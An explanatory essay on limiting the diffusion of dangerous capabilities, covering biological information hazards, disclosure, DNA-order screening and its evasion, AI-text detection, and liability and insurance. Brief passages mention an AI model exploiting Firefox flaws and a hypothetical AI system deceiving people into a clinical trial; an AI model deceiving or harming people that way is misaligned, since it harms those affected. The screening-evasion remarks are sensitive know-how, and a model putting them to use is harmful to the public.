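Even a warning or a ban can suggest to people that a weapon is worth having. Lewis and colleagues describe how, when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed biological weapons and used them in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda later started a bioterror programme because Americans seemed so worried about bioterrorism.

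Trying to suppress a finding late can also backfire, because an adversary may infer from the attempt that the secret is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What publishing and withholding achieved

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier called the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had reached a similar result by a different method, and each man had submitted a paper to a leading journal.

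The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise it. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

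The attempt to withhold the details delayed their publication by a few months but could not conceal the main result, which Fouchier had already announced. The public dispute drew still more attention to it. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds, while opponents thought the details would make an attack much easier. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. The dispute led flu researchers to pause similar experiments for a year, and the US government to review such work before funding it.

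In January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta and a colleague published a full account of how they had built horsepox from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century and to which almost nobody is now immune. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the account made it easier to recreate smallpox. Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, reply that skilled scientists could already learn the methods from published work, and that the task still takes advanced training and rare facilities. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, also sees no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning.

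The benefits of publishing the horsepox work seem small. The scientists built the virus because they wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, but Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for one weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby adds that they could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how they built it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that media coverage explained the dangerous implications to a much wider audience. The paper probably taught leading virologists little, but having the whole procedure in one place helps less skilled groups more.

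In 2022 researchers at a drug-discovery company published a warning that left out operational details. They had used an AI model that normally proposes medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them. They presented the work at a Swiss security conference, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies using such tools.

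This decision limited the data hazard but released the idea. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that the researchers had built their model from publicly available data and software, so a competent team could probably make its own list of molecules. Such a list would still be far from a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that the study proved how easily someone could redirect the model but did not prove that the molecules were toxic. An attacker would also have to make the molecules, and controls on chemical ingredients apply at that stage.

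OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages. It first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so the staged release limited access to that capability for only about six months.

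By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, Anderljung and Hazell describe how a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on healthcare in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until the student confessed, and the US government later added tests to its comment website to block automated submissions. Staged release let OpenAI look for this kind of problem before each step and stop at any stage, but OpenAI could not take back a version it had already released.

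### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups hold the same dangerous finding, only one of them has to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes publication too likely even if every group wants only to do good. Suppose *N* groups decide independently, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

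1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. It is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. Because one group is enough to make the finding public, the outcome depends on whichever group is most optimistic about publishing.

Real groups read the same papers and consult the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance would fall back to 10%. The true figure will usually lie between 10% and 65%.

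For example, until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions. Scientific journals can create the same problem. Inglesby points out that several may reject a dangerous paper, but its authors need only one to accept it.

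Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. For example, they could vote. If the ten groups publish only when at least six agree, the chance of wrongly publishing falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, again assuming independent mistakes. Groups that cannot talk to each other can each require stronger evidence before publishing, and raise that requirement when there are more groups. Giving every group a veto would block too many harmless findings. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it.

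Scientists have sometimes managed to pause research together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

The main objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. In any case, whistleblowing is a poor guide to whether to publish a way to make a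 pathogen, because a single mistake there could do far more harm than most leaks.

### How long a secret lasts

Even if every group kept quiet, secrecy would only work for a limited time, because someone else may make the same discovery. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He told nobody at first, but correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments.

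If others rediscover a finding at a constant rate of *h* a year, withholding it keeps it secret for an average of 1/*h* years. When *h* is 0.25, the average is four years, though half of such secrets last less than 2.8 years.

The value of this time depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they start on a countermeasure, such as a vaccine, as soon as they make the discovery, and need *L* years to finish it. If they publish at once, people are unprotected for all *L* years. Withholding shortens this on average by

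(1 − *e*⁻ʰᴸ) / *h*

With *h* at 0.25, the results are:

| Years unprotected if published at once | Chance the countermeasure is ready before rediscovery | Average years unprotected if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 29% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 8% | 6.3 |

Withholding a hazardous finding works best when defenders can finish a countermeasure before others are likely to rediscover the finding. It cuts the unprotected time by about four-fifths if the countermeasure takes two years, but by little more than a third if it takes ten. If nobody is working on a countermeasure, withholding only postpones the harm.

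The calculation assumes that secrecy does not slow the defenders down, but it can. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding it severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria that make the toxin, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins, so secrecy had also delayed the correction of a mistake.

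In the two-year example, if secrecy lengthened the defenders' work to six years, people would go unprotected for an average of 2.9 years, compared with two years if the scientists had published at once. Secrecy helps in this example only if the work still takes less than about 4.8 years.

News of a result can also raise the rate of rediscovery. If it doubles *h* from 0.25 to 0.5, withholding the details gains two years instead of four. The rate also depends on skill, since a state laboratory might soon rediscover something that a small terrorist group never would. Lewis and colleagues therefore argue that scientists can share easily rediscovered findings when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but should be more careful when there are many unskilled ones.

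### Publishing when the fix is ready

Security researchers deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. Researchers set a deadline to put pressure on slow makers and because attackers may find the flaw themselves. Publication then shows users why they should update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

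Delaying publication works well for software because a fix often takes weeks and one company can deliver it to everyone. Attackers can work from a fix that users don't have yet, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so researchers should wait until most users have the fix before publishing the details.

Biology rarely has one company that can repair a weakness, and vaccines can take years to develop. But when a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them, it spent months helping to repair the software before publishing the result in *Science* in October 2025. The team also gave the most sensitive data to an independent organisation that decides who may see them. The repaired software still missed some of the redesigned proteins.

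### The case for openness

Defenders often need the same information as attackers. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which suggested that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Some experts thought the researchers should not have published the result. Others thought the warning was useful because it prompted work on drugs that would not depend on vaccination.

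Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for openness in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and benefited more. This argument is strongest for software and weaker where defenders need years to respond, as they might with a new biological virus.

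Their essay also describes two US attempts to restrict dangerous information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also limited exports of encryption software, proposed built-in government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and government decisions later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

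These precedents suggest that broad legal bans on publication are hard to keep in place in the United States. They don't show that every restriction is unwise, because encryption mainly protects people, and one reader of bomb-making instructions can do far less damage than someone who starts a pandemic.

### Restricting biological data and AI training methods

Recent proposals for biology are narrower. In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data by risk. Nearly all of it would stay open, but only approved users could see certain new data that might teach an AI model how to make a virus more dangerous. These data could stay secret longer than most findings because they come from slow laboratory work that few groups can repeat.

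Data that are already public are much harder to restrict. When the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, trained its Evo 2 model in 2025, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Anyone with enough skill can download the model and train it further on those genomes, which remain in public databases.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers could withhold some discoveries and that, in extreme cases, governments could order inventors to keep patents secret. They describe such restrictions as blunt but sometimes justified. Barnett went further in 2026, arguing that lasting control over AI would require limits on research into more efficient training.

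Companies probably often rediscover each other's training methods, because many of them are working on the same problems and staff move between them. A company that keeps a method to itself may gain some months before others find it, with little harm to anyone else. A legal ban on publication would have to cover researchers in many countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that it could let governments control what AI research people publish.

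Governments can also act before a dangerous finding exists. Inglesby wants the main review to happen before anyone funds or starts the experiment, because many people have already read a paper by the time a journal considers it. US policy on dangerous flu research moved toward this in 2013. One condition for funding was that the modified virus could also arise through natural evolution, which ruled out creating a threat that would probably never have existed otherwise. Epstein finds no such condition in the 2024 policy, which, like earlier versions, applied only to government-funded research. A privately funded laboratory could therefore create such a virus without that review and then decide for itself whether to publish the method.

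## Which defences keep working after capabilities spread?

Once a method for making a dangerous virus is public, nobody can take it back. A government can still make the method harder to use, protect the people an attacker would target, and limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues call these three kinds of adaptation "avoidance", "defence" and "remedy".

Avoidance reduces harmful use, either by denying would-be attackers something they need or by deterring them with the threat of punishment. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt causes any harm. Remedy reduces the damage that follows the first harm.

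A simple formula shows why all three can outlast diffusion. If *N* people have a dangerous capability, each tries to misuse it *u* times a year on average, an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each success does damage *d*, the expected harm per year is

*H* = *N* × *u* × *s* × *d*

Diffusion raises *N*, the number of people with the capability. Weight security, chip controls and secrecy are all meant to keep *N* low, while avoidance lowers *u*, defence lowers *s* and remedy lowers *d*. A defence that halves *s* halves the harm whether ten people have the capability or ten thousand, so it prevents more total harm as *N* grows. But it can't keep the harm steady on its own. If *N* rises 100-fold and *s* falls by half, the harm still rises 50-fold.

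### An attack on the power grid

One example in the paper by Bernardi and colleagues is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. State hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI, so the grid is a realistic target.

The first step in avoiding attacks is to make agreements that help countries trace and prosecute attackers across borders. But the threat of punishment may not deter terrorist groups, which have less to fear from retaliation than governments do. Grid operators can also monitor their control systems and remove intruders before they reach anything important.

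Operators can defend themselves by using AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, as many software makers did in 2026, and by warning each other about attacks in progress. If attackers still cut the power, remedies include backup generators, compensation for the victims, and a restart procedure that staff have practised. These remedies support each other. A hospital with three days of generator fuel will have no power for two days if the grid takes five days to restart, but it will keep power throughout if drills have cut the restart to three days.

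A hospital's backup generator works equally well whether the attackers who cut the power used a closed model, a downloaded one or no model at all. It also works after a storm, so a hospital has reason to buy one regardless of any forecast about AI.

### An engineered virus

The same steps apply to someone who uses a model's advice to make a contagious virus. The attacker has to obtain genetic material, build the virus and release it. Checks on DNA orders are a form of avoidance. Clean air, masks and existing vaccines are defences, because they can stop a release from infecting anyone. Disease surveillance and new vaccines are remedies, which limit an outbreak that has begun. Some measures act at several points. Masks, for example, also help during an outbreak.

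**Disease surveillance** means testing hospital samples, sewage and similar sources for signs of an outbreak. A standard test finds only the virus it was designed for, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. Early detection matters a lot because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. Surveillance only gives a country more time to respond, so a country with no masks or vaccines to hand out gains little from it.

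**Protective equipment** blocks particles regardless of which virus they carry. An N95 mask has to filter out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, though it protects less when it fits badly. Supplying enough masks is difficult. If 10 million essential workers each use one disposable mask a day for six months, they need 1.8 billion masks. At 50 cents each that costs $900 million, and a factory making 2 million a day would take about two and a half years. Workers would need far fewer reusable respirators, since each can last for months with occasional new filters.

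**Air cleaning** removes or inactivates airborne viruses through ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light. In a room where the air mixes well, the steady concentration of virus is

*C* = *E* / (*kV*)

where *E* is the amount an infected person breathes out per hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *k* is the number of times an hour that the equipment replaces or cleans the air. Raising *k* from two to six cuts the concentration by two-thirds. The effect on infections is less certain, because people also catch diseases at close range and in buildings without the equipment. Fitting it takes years if owners wait for their next renovation.

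Imperfect barriers can stop an outbreak when combined. If each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, an outbreak shrinks once measures cut transmission by more than 60%. Three independent measures that each cut it by 30% would together cut it by 66%.

**Vaccines** need the longest preparation. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and factories took much longer to supply the world. A fast-growing outbreak would do most of its damage before then. One solution is to prepare the factories in advance. Polizzi's *Harnessing synthetic biology for the future of biosecurity* describes work at Imperial College London on a blueprint for making vaccines quickly and in large quantities. Her team uses yeast to produce virus-like particles, which imitate a virus's shell and provoke an immune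 response without containing its genes.

Another defence is a broad vaccine, given before an outbreak, that targets features many related viruses share. It may be easier for an attacker to defeat than a mask. The mousepox experiment suggested that someone could modify a virus to overcome vaccination, but a mask filters particles regardless of which virus they carry.

Governments have started to fund AI that would shorten these lead times. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a UK organisation that will work first on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for computing and model use. The lab made its plans public only in October 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

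### Checks on DNA orders

Most laboratories can order a particular stretch of DNA from a company. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is, before deciding whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a book.

An attacker needs only one careless supplier to get around DNA screening. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive and that suppliers who skip it may win the order.

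*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these targets were only just met and an attacker picked a supplier at random, screening would stop the order about 72% of the time. An attacker who tried five suppliers that did not warn each other would have an 81% chance of finding one that filled the order. Suppliers therefore need to report suspicious orders. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, since attackers could then go straight to them.

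Screening looks cheap for what it might prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software has lowered the cost. The ratio must depend heavily on the analysts' estimates of how likely and how deadly an attack would be, and nobody knows either well.

The United States has taken a long time to make screening compulsory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the process back to voluntary guidance in 2010. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, and the Trump administration withdrew that policy in 2025 and promised a replacement. It arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

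*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Approved systems must report flagged orders to the authorities. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

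Privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside the policy, and suppliers that serve only them don't have to screen. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers generally (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026).

The UK published screening guidance in 2024 but does not require suppliers to follow it. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), ministers were considering in August whether to amend existing laws to make screening compulsory. Screening is uneven across the EU. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, a screening condition on EU research funding and purchasing, and a screening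 requirement for every supplier in the bloc.

When one country regulates DNA synthesis, buyers can still order from foreign suppliers. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

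### Defences that wear out

Screening DNA orders still works after AI models spread, but it could lose its value if benchtop synthesisers spread too. These machines make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the buyer doesn't have to order it from a supplier. The new US policy therefore requires the machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

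The policy's requirements do not cover machines already in laboratories, a problem Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not oblige them to. If a machine lasts ten years and laboratories have bought them at a steady rate, half of the unlocked ones will still work five years after the rule takes effect. Like chip export controls, the rule limits new sales but not existing stock, so starting late keeps unlocked machines in use for longer.

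Attackers can also try to disguise an order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns in the same article that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Most screening systems look for resemblance to known threats, so Gammack expects them to become less reliable as AI learns to redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. The Microsoft-led team's redesigned proteins got past the software this way, although the team did not show that the proteins would be dangerous.

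Screening for dangerous sequences can recover from gaps if someone keeps paying for updates. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that a system that passes a test today may fail one a year later. The US policy requires NIST to maintain the list of dangerous sequences only if it has the funding.

Detectors of AI-made text, pictures and video have a harder problem, because better generators remove the very differences that detectors look for. Let *D* measure how different generated items are from genuine ones, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap. If half the items are generated, even the best possible detector is right with probability

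(1 + *D*) / 2

At *D* = 0.8 that is 90%, and at *D* = 0.2 it is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A platform can do better by examining many posts from one account, since small differences add up, but it needs more posts as *D* approaches zero.

Watermarks, hidden signals that a developer adds to a model's output, can still work when the output is convincing, but they depend on the developer controlling the model. Someone running a downloaded model may be able to remove them. Provenance records are more durable. A camera can attach a digital signature when it takes a picture, and viewers can check the signature however good fakes become. This method can't verify genuine pictures taken without a signature, so it becomes useful only after many people have suitable cameras and software.

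### When does more investment help the defenders?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts their finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall spending is low and defenders when it is high.

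A piece of software with 100 flaws shows how this can happen. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*, which rises with investment, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number

100 × *x*(1 − *x*)

When *x* is low, extra searching mostly turns up flaws the defender has missed, but when *x* is high, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker finds.

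The result changes if only a share *r* of users install each repair. An attacker targeting a random user can then exploit an average of 100 × *x*(1 − *rx*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if everyone installs repairs | Usable flaws if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 66 |
| 100% | 0 | 70 |

If fewer than half of users install the repairs, more investment by both sides helps the attacker, no matter how much they already invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises a similar worry about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, since Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only to companies that invest. If nobody can update old equipment, attackers may have the advantage for as long as it stays in use.

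Biology may favour attackers more permanently. Human bodies can't be updated overnight as software can, and finding a cure can be much harder than finding a poison. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The defenders' lead in AI would then be little help, and that lead would shrink further if the field reached a performance ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

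The number of attempts also matters, because a single contagious virus could cause a pandemic. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts gets through. A company can often survive one break-in, but the world might not survive an engineered pandemic if it had no remedies.

Defenders could still win in biology. Much of the attacker's advantage comes from a new pathogen being easier to make than a new cure. This matters less for masks and clean air, which work without anyone identifying the pathogen. Enough of them could stop a virus from spreading even if no treatment existed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the aim in either case is to move the balance towards defence.

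### What it costs to wait

A mask bought after a dangerous capability has spread still protects its wearer, so it is tempting to conclude that masks can wait. The trouble is the lead time. If a capability will diffuse at time *T*, a government decides to act at time *t*, and the defence takes *L* to build, people are exposed for

max(0, *t* + *L* − *T*)

Consider a stockpile that takes three years to build, against a capability that will diffuse one year from now.

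| When the government decides | When the stockpile is complete | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | Year 1 | 0 |
| Today | Year 3 | 2 |
| At diffusion, in year 1 | Year 4 | 3 |
| After a first attack, in year 3 | Year 6 | 5 |

Deciding to build the stockpile in year 3 would still be worthwhile, because it would protect people from year 6 onwards. But every month of delay from today adds a month of exposure, even though the capability won't spread for another year. The government could wait without adding exposure only if the stockpile took less than a year to build. If it took six months, for example, the government could wait six months.

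The table slightly overstates the harm of delay, because half a stockpile already protects some people. If protection grows evenly over the three years, starting today leaves a shortfall equal to eight months with no protection, and starting when the capabilities spread leaves one equal to 18 months. A year's delay then loses ten months of protection instead of twelve.

Governments also need time before they can decide how to respond. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, using the results in the next round. For an engineered virus, testers might find that a new model gives a novice useful help, officials might compare masks with air cleaning, and hospitals might install equipment and track infections. If the first two steps take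 a year, the government that starts today will have its stockpile in year 4.

Starting work on defences when a threat is forecast saves time. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widespread. By contrast, societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood the harm.

A government that waits for an attack before ordering supplies may also find none available. In early 2020, hospitals around the world needed masks at the same time, and factories could not keep up.

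## Can liability and insurance still help when they come late?

Liability law decides who pays when someone suffers harm. It compensates victims afterwards, and it makes companies more careful beforehand because they expect to pay. A court can order compensation years after a dangerous capability has spread, but the threat of paying can change a developer's decision to release a model only if the developer faces that threat before the release.

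Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that US courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Negligence is the clearest route for someone harmed by AI in the United States, but these cases are hard to win. The victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the harm, although nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe. Courts also ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver in a road accident was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI developer ran the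 standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Negligence law therefore has little effect on the decision to release a model, which matters most for diffusion.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If the developer can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected bill is just $10 million. In general, if *p* is the chance of the accident, *D* the damage and *A* the most the developer can pay,

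expected loss = *p* × *D*

expected bill = *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

A $50 million safety measure that removed this risk would save society $100 million but save the developer only $10 million in liability. The developer also has no financial reason to prefer a $20 billion accident to a $200 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Strict liability makes it easier to win a case against the company but does not increase what the company can pay.

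*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt any of them. Smaller developers are more likely to be unable to pay a judgment against them. But even the largest companies could not pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

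### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

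His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so split equally, each participant would receive another $20 million.

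However, a $2 billion award matches the risk only if the developer is sure to face such a case. If one in ten equally risky releases led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion. The method therefore depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. If there are *k* of them, and *M* is the most a developer and its insurers can pay each time, punitive damages can cover catastrophes costing up to

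*k* × *M*

If *M* is $10 billion, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover $10 trillion in damage, but ten would cover only $100 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a large one. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes awarding the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This would help if courts could identify those cases.

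The legal obstacles are large. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times ordinary compensation. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to make such a big change, though legislators could.

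Critics also doubt that juries can estimate a tiny risk of catastrophe when experts disagree about it. Weil replies that juries don't have to be accurate in every case, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. They would also know how the system had failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance would not. He would make insurance compulsory because developers may underestimate the danger, and an insurer that makes the same mistake loses money. A developer would have to buy cover or show that it had enough capital of its own before releasing the model.

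Cristian Trout, who wrote the 2025 paper on insurance, doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he argues that they would send developers a noisy signal and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He proposes that the government insure the losses that private companies can't and charge developers according to their risk. Developers would then pay regularly, not just after an accident and a lawsuit. But officials would have to make the same difficult estimate that Weil leaves to juries.

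### How insurers price and police a risk

An insurer charges enough to cover the claims it expects, its costs and a profit. According to Trout, claims typically come to 40% to 60% of premiums. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion claim, the expected claims are $10 million a year, and the premium is $20 million if claims make up 50% of premiums. If better safeguards halved the risk and the insurer could confirm it, the developer would save $10 million a year.

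But insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making the company pay part of each loss, inspecting its operations, and requiring certain precautions. They can also refuse to insure a company. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects the greatest benefit from compulsory insurance limited to catastrophes. He would not let developers meet the requirement with an insurer they own.

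Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters better than governments. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums for US nuclear plants that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before the September 11 attacks, US insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost the industry $32.5 billion, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they recognise, even uncertain ones, but fail badly with those they have not considered. Similarly, a government that waited until after a first AI catastrophe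 to make insurance compulsory might find that insurers had just stopped selling it.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s US electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which settled who would be liable for an accident, capped their liability, made insurance compulsory and provided government support for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect reactors and raise premiums for riskier ones.

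Nuclear plant owners also police each other. Their mutual insurer requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once got a chief executive dismissed by passing ignored warnings to the company's board and the government regulator.

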